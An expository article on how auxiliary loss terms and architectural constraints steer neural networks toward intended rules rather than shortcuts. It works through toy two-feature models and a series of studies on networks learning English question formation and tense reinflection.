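# Auxiliary losses and architectural constraints as ways to select the intended generalization

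## Models that fit the same data and behave differently, and two ways to choose between them

In machine learning, a model learns a rule from examples. Developers choose a family of functions, now usually a neural network with many adjustable weights, and an optimiser changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, which measures the model's error on the training examples. Very different rules can fit those examples equally well but give different outputs on other kinds of input, and developers usually want only one of these rules. They can steer training towards it by restricting what the network can compute, or by adding a term to the loss that penalises the intended rule less than the others.

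### Why the data leave the rule open

Suppose a company trains a program to sort scanned letters into urgent and routine, and in the training set every urgent letter came in a red envelope and every routine letter in a white one. A program that reads the text and a program that looks only at the envelope will both sort the training letters perfectly. They are *training-equivalent solutions*, meaning models or rules that score the same on the training data but differ on other inputs. The designers want the program to judge by the text, so that generalization is the *intended rule*. Judging by the envelope is an *unintended rule*, meaning another rule that fits the same training data. It is also a *shortcut*, an unintended rule based on a cue that predicts the label in training but not in use.

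The usual check, testing the program on letters set aside at random, does not show which rule the program learned, because those letters contain the same coincidence. An urgent letter in a white envelope would help, because the intended and unintended rules give different answers for it. Training examples like this are called *disambiguating data*. If the company instead keeps such letters out of training and uses them to see which rule the program learned, they form a *generalization set*.

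*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one training-equivalent solution to another. Gordon and desJardins quote a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that every learner needs such a bias, because a learner that admits every possible rule and ranks none above another can conclude nothing about cases it has not seen. Trained neural networks have a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to adopt the simpler of several rules that fit the data. Envelope colour is much simpler than the meaning of a letter, so in this example the bias favours the unintended rule.

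Large models show the same ambiguity. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. They took production-grade pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They then ran the resulting models through stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to expose the rule a model uses. In every application, models that had matched on ordinary held-out data performed differently on the stress tests. These differences matter because all the models should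 have failed in the same way if the training data had simply been wrong for the job. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that yield different predictions outside the training distribution.

### The two methods as formulas

Write L(f) for the training loss of a function f. Let F be a broad class of functions, such as everything a large general-purpose network can compute, and H a smaller class inside it. The two methods are then:

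- minimise L(f) over all f in H
- minimise L(f) + λR(f) over all f in F

The smaller class H comes from an *architectural constraint*, a feature of the network's structure or information flow meant to steer which solution it learns. The term λR(f) is an *auxiliary loss*, also called a penalty or soft regularizer, which is added to the main training loss to favour some solutions over others. R(f) is high for functions the designers want to avoid, and λ sets how much R(f) counts relative to the main loss.

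The same assumption can often be expressed as either an architectural constraint or an auxiliary loss. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers, 2017) gives the example of a designer who believes that the data vary in only a few ways. The designer can build a layer with very few neurons, or keep the layer wide and penalise its sensitivity to changes in the input. Liang's Princeton lecture slides, *Deep Learning Basics Lecture 3*, use Lagrange multipliers to show that minimising L subject to R ≤ r amounts to minimising L + λ*R for some λ*. The equivalence is cleanest when the loss is convex, which a neural network's loss is not, and λ* isn't known in advance because it depends on the data.

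Both can be interpreted using Bayesian statistics. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rule after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which the data term corresponds to the loss and the prior term to the penalty. A penalty therefore assigns the disfavoured rules a low prior probability. The *Weight Decay* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning derives this for a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If the prior on each weight is a bell curve around zero with variance τ², the noise in the labels has variance σ², and there are n examples, then the penalty's weight is λ = σ²/(nτ²). This weight is larger when the prior is narrower and smaller when there is more data.

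Restricting the class to H gives every rule outside it a prior probability of zero. Updating on evidence multiplies that prior, so an excluded rule stays at zero no matter how much evidence supports it. Ghodsi, in *Deep Learning*, calls this an "infinitely strong prior" and gives convolutional networks as an example.

A hard constraint is also the limit of a penalty λR(f) as λ grows without bound, where R is zero for functions in H and positive for all others. Once λ is large enough, the penalty on a function outside H exceeds whatever advantage the function had in training loss, so in the limit only functions in H can be selected. This requires R to be zero on all of H. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squares of all the weights, is zero only when every weight is zero, so an infinite λ would yield a model that ignores its inputs. A very large λ also makes optimisation numerically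 difficult, which is a practical reason to build a constraint into the model if it must hold exactly.

### Two features that agree in training

A model with two weights can show how the methods differ. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the target is x₁. In the training data x₂ always equals x₁, so the output is (w₁ + w₂)x₁ and every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly. The intended rule is (1, 0) and the shortcut is (0, 1), but (3, −2) fits just as well. If x₂ = −x₁ when the model is used, the output becomes (w₁ − w₂)x₁, which is x₁ for the intended rule, −x₁ for the shortcut and 5x₁ for (3, −2).

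Under plain gradient descent, the random initialisation determines how the trained model behaves after the flip. The two inputs are identical in training, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. If that difference is 0.3, the trained model outputs 0.3 for x₁ = 1 after the flip, where the right answer is 1. A different seed gives a different output, which makes this a minimal example of the seed-dependence that D'Amour and colleagues measured.

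Deleting x₂ from the model leaves w₁ = 1 as the only solution, and the flip does no harm. For the penalty, take R = w₁² + c·w₂², where c says how much more a unit of w₂² costs than a unit of w₁². Let λ be vanishingly small, so that the fit stays exact and the penalty only breaks the tie. Substituting w₂ = 1 − w₁ gives

w₁² + c(1 − w₁)²

and setting the derivative, 2w₁ − 2c(1 − w₁), to zero gives w₁ = c/(1 + c).

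| Method | w₁ | w₂ | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty, c = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty, c = 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Penalty, c = 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 |

With c = 1, the penalty is ordinary weight decay. It splits the weight evenly between x₁ and x₂, and the two halves cancel when x₂ flips. Because it penalizes both weights equally, it carries no information about which feature the designers intended. With c = 9, nine tenths of the weight is on x₁, but a tenth is still on the shortcut. In Bayesian terms, c is the ratio of w₁'s prior variance to w₂'s, so c = 9 corresponds to a prior belief that w₂ is typically a third the size of w₁.

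Raising λ does not remove the remaining weight on x₂. With c = 9, λ = 0.1 and inputs whose mean square is 1, the two weights keep their nine-to-one ratio but shrink to a sum of about 0.92, so the model now errs on ordinary inputs too. Penalizing only w₂, with R = w₂², does remove it, because the intended solution then has zero penalty and any positive λ selects (1, 0) exactly. Both deleting x₂ and penalizing only w₂ require knowing that x₂ is the feature to distrust. A designer with disambiguating data would need neither method. One noiseless example with x₂ = −x₁ requires w₁ − w₂ = 1, and together with w₁ + w₂ = 1 that leaves only (1, 0).

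### When the shortcut fits better

Perfect ties between models are convenient but probably rare. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish them from cases where the shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution, citing a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they already judged cancerous, so the ink conveyed some of their judgment, which may have drawn on facts that no photograph shows. The most accurate predictor for those photographs has to use the ink. That predictor would be useless in a clinic that runs the network before a doctor examines the lesion.

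A penalty must then outweigh a real advantage. Write the losses of the intended and unintended rules as Lᵢ and Lᵤ, and their penalties as Rᵢ and Rᵤ, with Rᵤ larger. The intended rule has the lower total when

Lᵢ + λRᵢ < Lᵤ + λRᵤ, that is, when λ > (Lᵢ − Lᵤ)/(Rᵤ − Rᵢ).

With losses of 0.05 and 0.02 and a penalty gap of 1 between the rules, λ must exceed 0.03. If the gap is only 0.1, λ must exceed 0.3. If the penalty is higher for the intended rule, no λ works, and a larger λ does more harm.

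Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee that a network will drop the shortcut, because it can usually mix the two rules. Let a be the degree of reliance on the shortcut, from 0 to 1, and suppose the loss is 0.02 + 0.03(1 − a)² and the penalty is a². The endpoints have the same losses and penalties as before. The minimum is at a = 0.03/(0.03 + λ), so a is still 0.5 at the threshold. Reducing a to 0.1 takes λ = 0.27, and no finite λ reduces it to zero. A penalty proportional to a, rather than a², removes the shortcut completely once λ reaches 0.06. Dive into Deep Learning describes the same contrast for weights in general. Penalising their squares leaves many small weights, while penalising their absolute values sets many exactly to zero.

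The preference needed for the intended rule looks larger in Bayesian terms. Suppose the losses are average negative log-likelihoods, and the unintended rule's loss is lower by 0.03 per example. Over a thousand examples the difference adds up to 30, so a prior would have to favour the intended rule by a factor of e³⁰, about ten trillion, to offset it. A designer who keeps λ fixed relative to the average loss as the dataset grows is in effect assuming an ever stronger prior.

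*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) gives a measured example of such a trade from particle physics, where the task was to distinguish sprays of particles that come from gluons from those that come from W bosons. Glowacki trained one network on the classification loss alone and another with an added term, at λ = 0.1, that penalised any change in the output when a random change of reference frame (a Lorentz boost) altered the input. The penalty barely changed accuracy on the training task, which was 94.2% without it and 94.0% with it. When top quarks replaced the W bosons at test time, the plain network scored 0.42 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance, so what it had learned was misleading. The penalised network scored 0.53, an improvement but only to about chance. On the milder substitution of Z bosons, the penalised network was slightly ahead, 0.943 against 0.936,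 but with three training runs each that gap is within the noise.

### What deletion costs

The examples so far favour deleting x₂ because they assumed it was useless. Suppose the target was really 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The training data would be the same, since x₁ and x₂ coincide there, and a model without x₂ would still fit them perfectly. When x₂ later varies independently of x₁, the reduced model's best weight is w₁ = 0.5, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.25 if both inputs have mean square 1, however much data it is trained on. The penalised model with c = 9 and λ = 0.01 can learn from the new data, reaching weights of about 0.495 and 0.459 and an error below 0.002.

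Deleting a feature can hurt even when it measures the same thing as another feature. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example with two thermometers side by side, each with a little independent noise, and a model whose two weights sum to 2. Unregularized least squares may choose weights of 501 and −499 because the tiny differences between the readings happen to match noise in the labels. The sum of squared weights is 500,002 for that solution and 2 for the weights (1, 1), so even a very small penalty on that sum favours averaging the two readings. Removing one thermometer also prevents the extreme weights, but the remaining weights are (2, 0), and instrument noise then adds twice as much variance to the output as it would with (1, 1).

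The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* shows the same failure in rule learning. Its learner predicts which articles a user will read, using only rules of the form "this property and that property". This restriction lets it predict unseen cases after seeing 5 of the 16 possible combinations. If the user then reads an article that no such rule can accommodate, no hypotheses remain, so the failure is visible. A neural network with the wrong restriction still returns its best available fit, and the developers may mistake the remaining error for noise.

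### Wilson's case against restriction, and what counts as exclusion

For similar reasons, Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He recommends combining a very flexible class of functions with a soft inductive bias, which prefers some solutions without ruling any out. Course notes from the University of Regina summarize the main reason, which is that a complete space of hypotheses is sure to contain the right one.

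Wilson's running example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on wⱼ, the coefficient of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1, so the penalty grows with the power. The model fits a line to points that lie on one and uses higher powers as needed when the data are more complicated. He compared this model at order 15 with unpenalised polynomials of order 15 and order 2, on three regression problems and a range of training-set sizes, and it did as well as or better than both throughout. The same approach applies to network design. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the response. Instead of building in these constraints, one could start from a fully connected network and penalise both the connections that a convolutional network lacks and any differences between weights that it would share.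 Residual pathway priors are a more practical version of this idea.

He also has a theoretical argument. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n],

where P(h) is the prior probability of the learned hypothesis h, fixed before seeing the n examples. The size of the whole class appears nowhere. A hypothesis with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, learned from 10,000 examples, has a true error within about 0.06 of its training error at 95% confidence, however many wild alternatives the network could also have represented.

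This is a good answer to the worry that flexible models must overfit. It helps much less in choosing between intended and unintended rules, because "true error" here means error on new data from the training distribution. In the letter-sorting example, both rules satisfy the bound, and a prior that favours simplicity gives the envelope rule the better guarantee because its description is shorter. Wilson's recommendation applies to this choice only where the soft bias favours the intended rule, and choosing such a bias requires knowledge of the problem, just as choosing a restriction does.

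Glowacki argues that an architecture can rule solutions out, but can also create a soft bias towards some of them, as penalties do. Enlarging a network lets it compute more functions, yet in his account it also strengthens the bias towards simple solutions, because these come to occupy a larger share of the possible weight settings. He counts skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, as another soft bias.

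This can happen in the two-feature model without a penalty. If we divide x₂ by 3 before it enters the network and start both weights at zero, gradient descent moves the second weight a third as fast, and the smaller input reduces that weight's contribution by another factor of three. Training ends with effective weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same solution that the penalty gave for c = 9. The network can still represent any combination of x₁ and x₂, and would learn a different one if the data required it.

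Architectural constraints come in two kinds. *Exclusion* makes the network unable to represent the unintended rule, as when the designer deletes x₂. An *architectural preference* leaves the network able to represent that rule but makes it harder to learn, as when the designer scales x₂ down. A preference has the same strengths and weaknesses as a penalty, because the training data can outweigh either one. This is useful if the designer was wrong about x₂, but harmful if the unintended rule fits the training set better.

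A designer can tell the kinds apart by asking whether any setting of the weights would compute the unintended rule, but it is easy to get the answer wrong. If the company's scanned letters are converted to greyscale, the network can still use envelope colour, because red paper comes out darker than white. Passing on only the transcribed text would come closer to excluding it. Convolutional networks are a real example. Their structure is supposed to guarantee that they treat a shifted image consistently, but their coarse sampling of images introduces distortions, known as aliasing, that break the guarantee. Wilson cites a finding that vision transformers, which have no such guarantee built in, can be more consistent under shifts after training than convolutional networks.

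## Forming English questions with networks built around parse trees

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as *does* or *can*, to the front. *The zebra does chuckle* becomes *Does the zebra chuckle?* A learner who hears only short examples like this one could conclude that the rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary or to move the first auxiliary. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that separate the two rules, yet they all learn the main-verb rule. He concluded that they must have an inborn bias towards grammatical structure over word order. Other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are. With neural networks, an experimenter can remove this uncertainty by leaving every such sentence out of the training data, and can then change the architecture to see what produces the bias.

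### Two tasks with two rules each

For *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) generated 100,000 training examples from a small grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. The last symbol of each input indicates whether the network should copy the statement or turn it into a question. Subjects with a relative clause, such as *the newts who don't fly*, appear only in the copying examples. The main verb's auxiliary is therefore also the first auxiliary in every question example, so moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front and moving the first auxiliary to the front both fit the question examples perfectly.

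The generalization set contains questions of the withheld kind, on which the rules disagree:

| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Input statement | Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. |
| Output if the network moves the main verb's auxiliary (intended rule) | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |
| Output if it moves the first auxiliary (unintended rule) | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |

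Most networks garbled some of the later words in these long questions, so McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word, which is enough to tell the rules apart. Nearly all the networks began their questions with one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time. A score near zero therefore means a network consistently followed the unintended rule, and a score near 0.5 means it mixed the two rules.

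A network could do well on questions because of a quirk of the task, such as common word sequences, without a general bias towards grammatical structure. The second task, tense reinflection, guards against this. The network must put a past-tense sentence into the present, which requires choosing between singular and plural verbs. For *my zebra by the yaks swam*, the intended rule makes the verb agree with its subject, *zebra*, and produces *swims*, while the unintended rule makes it agree with the nearest preceding noun, *yaks*, and produces *swim*. As in the question task, all the training examples fit both rules.

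The standard networks of the time were sequential. An encoder reads the sentence one word at a time, updating a vector called the hidden state, and a decoder then writes the output one word at a time from the encoder's final state. McCoy and colleagues combined three types of recurrent unit, the component that updates the hidden state, with three settings for attention, which gives the decoder access to all the encoder's earlier states. On questions, the median scores of the combinations that learned the training task ranged from 0.01 to 0.78. One combination scored between 0.17 and 0.90 depending only on the random seed. The 0.78 came from a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with one type of attention. Judged on questions alone, this network would have seemed biased towards grammatical structure, but no sequential network had a median above 0.04 on tense. The transformer, the architecture behind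 current language models, did no better at first. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Petty and Frank found that transformers trained from scratch also followed word order on tense.

### Computing along a supplied parse

A parse tree shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases, and how those phrases group into larger ones. The tree-based encoder that McCoy and colleagues used takes this tree as an input. It starts with a vector for each word and uses a learned function to combine the vectors of sister nodes into one vector for the phrase they form. It repeats this up the tree until a single vector represents the whole sentence. The tree-based decoder starts with a single vector at the top of the tree, splits it into two, splits those in turn, and outputs a word at the end of each branch.

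The tense example suggests why this could favour the intended rule. In *my zebra by the yaks swam*, the encoder joins *my* with *zebra*, and separately joins *the* with *yaks* before adding *by*. It then joins the two phrases to form the subject, and joins the subject with *swam*. Information about *zebra* passes through three joins to reach the verb, and information about *yaks* passes through four. A sequential network instead reads *yaks* immediately before the verb and *zebra* three words earlier. The tree thus shortens the path from *zebra* to the verb, much as dividing x₂ by 3 in the two-feature model made x₁ easier to learn.

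McCoy and colleagues tried tree-based and sequential versions of each half of the network, using GRUs without attention. The table gives medians over 100 random initialisations on the question task.

| Encoder | Decoder | Whole output correct, ordinary test set | First word correct, generalization set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Sequential | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Tree | Sequential | 0.96 | 0.13 |
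| Sequential | Tree | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Tree | Tree | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The network with trees in both its encoder and decoder was the only one that learned the task and also followed the intended rule. It produced the entire question correctly on 69% of the generalization set, while every other network was close to zero. It scored 0.94 on the tense task.

This success required much more information than the sequential networks had. The tree network received the correct parse of every input and output, although an output's parse isn't normally available before the output exists. For questions, the output parse reveals part of the answer. The tree for *Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?* has a place for an auxiliary inside the relative clause and none next to *chuckle*, so its shape alone shows which auxiliary moved. That may be why the decoder's tree mattered so much more than the encoder's.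 In the tense task, the output parse doesn't reveal the answer, because *swims* and *swim* occupy the same place in the same tree. The 0.94 on tense is therefore better evidence of a real bias than the 0.99 on questions.

### An architecture designed for hierarchy that did not produce it

The Ordered Neurons LSTM, or ON-LSTM, was meant to have the same bias without being given parses. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a separate memory vector. The ON-LSTM ranks the entries of that vector and never lets an entry change to a greater degree than the entries ranked before it. Some entries can then hold information across a long phrase while others change every few words, which gives the network a rough, implicit tree.

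McCoy and colleagues trained 100 of these networks, which got 93% of ordinary test outputs exactly right. They scored 0.05 on the generalization set, about the same as a standard LSTM, and also scored 0.05 on the tense task. Other researchers had already found that the ON-LSTM was not much better than a plain LSTM at recovering sentence structure, and that its apparent success in the original paper came largely from the method of analysis. The design allowed the network to use hierarchy, but the word-order rule fitted the training data just as well, so training did not favor a hierarchical rule.

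### Which part of the tree network matters

A tree network differs from a sequential one in how it computes and in being given each sentence's parse. McCoy and colleagues tested these differences separately with two controls. In one, they kept the tree network but replaced every parse with a right-branching tree, which joins the last two words first and then adds the remaining words one by one from right to left. The score fell to 0.05 on questions and 0.07 on tense. In this tree *yaks* joins directly with *swam*, so the wrong noun is now closest to the verb. In the other control, they gave a sequential GRU the correct parse by adding brackets around the phrases in its input and output text. Its score improved to 0.35 on questions but was 0.00 on tense.

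| Network | Parse supplied | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Correct | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Tree | Right-branching | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sequential | Correct, as brackets in the text | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The bias therefore required both the correct parse and a network whose computation followed it. A designer using this approach must already know the structure of every training example that the intended rule depends on, and providing the wrong structure works no better than providing none.

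To test whether the tree network could learn a rule about word order, McCoy and colleagues added examples to the training sets so that some sets clearly supported the intended rule and others the unintended one. Tree and sequential networks both reached 100% first-word accuracy on either version of the question task. On the tense task, the tree network reached 99% and the sequential network 91%, whichever rule the data supported. The tree structure therefore biases the network toward the intended rule but does not prevent it from learning the other. The experiment did not vary the number of examples supporting the unintended rule, so it does not measure how strong the bias is.

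Disambiguating data for one task did little to make a network apply the rule to the other. McCoy and colleagues trained a sequential GRU on questions and tense together, with disambiguating data for only one of them. On the ambiguous task, the GRU scored 0.09 when that task was questions and 0.17 when it was tense. They then rewrote the tense sentences with auxiliaries, so that both tasks used the same verb forms. The tense score rose to 0.99, while the question score fell to 0.01. They suspect that even this rise did not come from transferring the rule. The question data include sentences to be copied, such as *my zebras by the yak do read*, in which the verb visibly agrees with a distant subject, and these sentences also disambiguate the tense task.

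### Stacks in place of parses

Parsing programs often use a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. When a relative clause interrupts a sentence, the program can leave the unfinished main clause on the stack, parse the relative clause, and then return to the main clause. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, gave networks a stack and trained them on sentences without parses.

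An ordinary stack either adds an item or does not, and gradient descent cannot adjust an all-or-nothing choice in small steps. A *differentiable stack* performs several actions at once, each to some degree. In the simpler of the two versions that DuSell and Cotterell tested, the network assigns probabilities to pushing a new item, doing nothing, and popping the top item. It then averages the three resulting stacks, weighted by these probabilities.

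Suppose that each item is a single number, that the top item is 0.8 with 0.2 below it, and that the new item is 0.4. With probabilities of 0.6 for pushing, 0.3 for doing nothing and 0.1 for popping, the new top is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

A small change in the probabilities changes this value slightly, so ordinary training can tune the probabilities without labels for the correct action at each word.

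The second version is nondeterministic. It simulates a pushdown automaton, a simple machine with a stack and a few internal states, and considers every sequence of actions the machine could have taken so far. The network then reads an average of the top stack items from these sequences, weighted by sequence. This lets it keep several analyses of a sentence until later words favour one.

DuSell and Cotterell put these stacks into small transformers with five layers and about 200,000 parameters. The stacks replaced the attention in either the third layer or both the second and fourth. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct output, averaged over the generalization set. The table shows means over five runs on the question task. All these models mastered the ordinary test set.

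| Transformer | Whole question, intended rule | Whole question, unintended rule | First word, intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 0.5% | 11.2% | 64.5% |
| Simple stack | 3.9% | 20.2% | 32.5% |
| Nondeterministic stack | 31.8% | 1.8% | 73.2% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1% | 6.7% | 86.2% |

The 32% for whole questions is higher than the 0% typical of earlier networks without parses, but less than half of the 69% that the tree network achieved with parses. It also varied a great deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. On first words, the single nondeterministic stack's lead over the plain transformer is well within the variation between runs. The plain transformer already got more than half of the first words right, possibly because these models learned to predict the input sentence as well as the output, an objective that *Learning Syntax Without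 Planting Trees* (2024) examines. DuSell and Cotterell report that weight decay generally weakened the tendency to follow the intended rule, which fits the earlier point that a general-purpose penalty carries no information about what the designers want.

The tense results are weaker. In a simplified task where every verb uses *do*, the nondeterministic stack raised the probability of the intended output from 14.5% to 41.6%, but the unintended output was still more likely, at 52.1%. The stack made no real difference on the original tense task, where the unintended output had a probability of 93.6% with the stack and 90.5% with the plain transformer. McCoy and colleagues expect a hierarchical bias to appear on both tasks, and by that standard the stack does not provide one. This is understandable, because the network does not have to push and pop at phrase boundaries, and its other layers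 still use ordinary attention. Like the ON-LSTM, the stack makes a hierarchical solution possible but does not ensure that training reaches it, though on questions training did so more often.

### Depth, width and the text seen beforehand

Some architectural preferences come from choices that designers make for other reasons, such as a model's size and shape. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) studied these choices in T5 models, a family of encoder-decoder transformers from Google. They took models already trained on about 34 billion words of web text and trained them further on the ambiguous question task. They then related accuracy on whole questions to the number of parameters, with both on the same scale. The slope was 0.70 when the extra parameters came from more layers, 0.25 when they came from wider feed-forward layers, and 0.13 when they came from longer hidden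 vectors. Removing decoder layers reduced accuracy on questions more than removing encoder layers did, which recalls the importance of the decoder in the tree networks.

Mueller and Linzen suggest that each layer might combine the phrases built by the layer below, so that a deeper network can represent deeper trees, but they did not look inside the models to check. In models they trained from scratch on 5 million words of speech to children, adding layers helped only up to a point. The first-word score rose from 0.49 with two layers in each half to 0.73 with eight, then slipped to 0.70 with sixteen.

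The choice of text mattered about as much. The same eight-layer model scored only 0.46 after training on 10 million words of Wikipedia. Adding the speech to a 100-million-word Wikipedia corpus did not help, and the score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Mueller and Linzen think that simpler vocabulary or shorter sentences may make grammatical structure easier to learn. Either way, the models' bias on the question task came partly from earlier training data. Ordinary text contains some sentences that separate the two rules, so these results are not as clean a test of architecture as McCoy and colleagues' are.

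### Parse trees in larger language models

Later work moved from artificial tasks to models that predict ordinary text. Syntactic language models generate a sentence together with its parse, usually as a sequence of words and brackets. Like the tree encoder, *compositional* ones also compute a single vector for each phrase, which they do when they reach its closing bracket. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025) compared sixteen such designs in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, all at the size of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained the models on automatically parsed news text and tested their knowledge of grammar on sets of sentences designed for that purpose.

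They repeated the test with wrong trees, using a transformer that reads brackets but has no special components for phrases. It scored 73.1 on the grammar tests with real parses, against 64.1 for a model that saw only words. It scored 54.2 with trees that always branch to the left and 42.5 with trees that always branch to the right. These scores show that the gain cannot be explained by the extra computation per word that brackets provide by making the sequence longer. As in McCoy and colleagues' experiment, incorrect structure did not help, and here it was worse than no structure.

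Correct brackets in the text helped this transformer more than they had helped the sequential GRU. One likely reason is that news text contains sentences that only the correct grammatical rules explain, and brackets may make that evidence easier to use. McCoy and colleagues had removed such sentences from their training data.

Adding explicit composition raised the score further, to 82.4 in the best design. But four designs that used a small separate network to combine phrases of varying length scored between 40.8 and 51.9, well below the model with no trees. Zhao and colleagues think the small network could not handle the interactions among so many parts.

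Some of the designs impose an exclusion, not just a preference. Once a phrase is complete, they hide its words from all later steps, which can then use only the phrase's vector. No setting of the weights lets the model consult the hidden words directly. In the best design, hiding the words raised the grammar score from 80.1 to 82.4. But when Zhao and colleagues trained the models to summarise news articles, hiding the words lowered the average score for overlap with human summaries from 20.3 to 16.0, below the 18.8 of the model without trees. A summary often needs the exact words of the article, so the restriction removed information the task required, as deleting x₂ did when x₂ turned out to matter.

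Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, tested whether these advantages persist in larger models. They included a control that most earlier studies lacked, a model that reads meaningless pause symbols between words. These symbols add a similar amount of computation but no information about grammar. One of their measures was BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability.

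| Model | BLiMP, 500 million parameters | BLiMP, 1 billion parameters | Average on 11 other tasks, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 72.3 | 79.7 | 53.2 |
| Words and two pauses after each | 72.7 | 80.4 | 55.8 |
| Words and brackets | 82.8 | 81.8 | 53.6 |
| Words and brackets, closing brackets doubled | 83.7 | 81.0 | 55.9 |

Brackets raised BLiMP scores by more than ten points at 500 million parameters, but by only one or two at a billion. The larger models also trained on about a hundred times as much text, from a broader range of sources, so the table does not show how much of the difference is due to size and how much to data. On the other tasks, which include commonsense and science questions, the better of the two bracket models only matched the model with pauses. Masks that restrict attention to follow the parse did not consistently improve on plain attention at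 the smaller sizes, and Wang and colleagues did not train masked models at a billion parameters.

None of these benchmarks isolates the rule for questions. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested it by checking whether models give a correctly formed question a higher probability than one with the wrong auxiliary in front. They trained transformers on 10 to 100 million words of the kind of language that children encounter. With all sentences that directly support the intended rule removed, the models trained on 10 million words scored 55.7%, where chance is 50%. They scored 55.0% when such sentences were included at their natural rate of about 0.2%, and the model trained on 100 million words scored 51.9%. Yang and colleagues also tried a transformer whose training steers its attention towards the parse, as well as two other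 built-in biases. All three improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with questions or the other constructions in the benchmark. GPT-5.4, a far larger commercial model from OpenAI, scored above 90% on every type of sentence in the benchmark.

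## Forming English questions with an added loss

Later experiments on the question and tense tasks kept an ordinary network and changed its loss. Some only gave the network more words to predict, with no information about grammar. Another added a penalty computed from parse trees, which the network needs only during training.

### Predicting the statement as well as the question

McCoy and colleagues trained their networks with a *sequence-to-sequence* objective, which counts errors only in the output. A *language modelling* objective counts errors on every word, including the words of the input. One training example consists of the statement *my walrus does move the dogs that do wait*, a marker that asks for a question, and the question *does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?* With punctuation and the marker this makes 21 symbols, and the question begins at the twelfth. If pᵢ is the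 probability that the model gives to the correct symbol i after seeing the symbols before it, the language modelling loss is

−(log p₁₂ + … + log p₂₁) − (log p₁ + … + log p₁₁).

The terms from 12 to 21 are the sequence-to-sequence loss. The terms from 1 to 11 are an auxiliary loss with λ = 1.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues compared these objectives and three others in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*. *Prefix language modelling* uses the same kind of network as language modelling but drops the loss terms for the input. *Classification* trains the network only to predict which of four auxiliaries should begin the question, and *cloze completion* trains it to fill in blanks where an auxiliary could stand. They trained small transformers from scratch on English questions and tense, and on three further tasks: forming German questions, turning active sentences into passive ones,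 and choosing the right form of a verb at the end of a sentence.

Nearly all the models mastered the ordinary test sets, but only language modelling scored well on the generalization sets of all five tasks. On English questions, it chose the right first word about 76% of the time, averaged over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%. Ahuja and colleagues then varied the depth, width and number of attention heads for the other four objectives, but none of these objectives matched that score. Prefix language modelling came closest, with 60% at twelve layers. It is also the most informative comparison, because it differs from language modelling only in lacking the auxiliary terms. On German questions and passives, it did as well as language modelling in some settings, so those terms are not always necessary.

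The same change of loss worked for a GRU, the type of sequential network that had mostly followed word order in the 2020 experiments. A GRU trained to predict every word learned the intended rule for questions, while one trained with the sequence-to-sequence loss did not.

The penalties in the two-feature model were lower for the intended rule, but this auxiliary loss is equal for both rules, because a network can predict statements perfectly and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. No value of λ would therefore make the intended rule's total loss lower. The added term must instead act through what the network learns during training. To predict *do* after *my zebras by the yak*, a network has to keep track of *zebras*. Once it tracks the main subject, it needs to learn little more to find the main verb's auxiliary.

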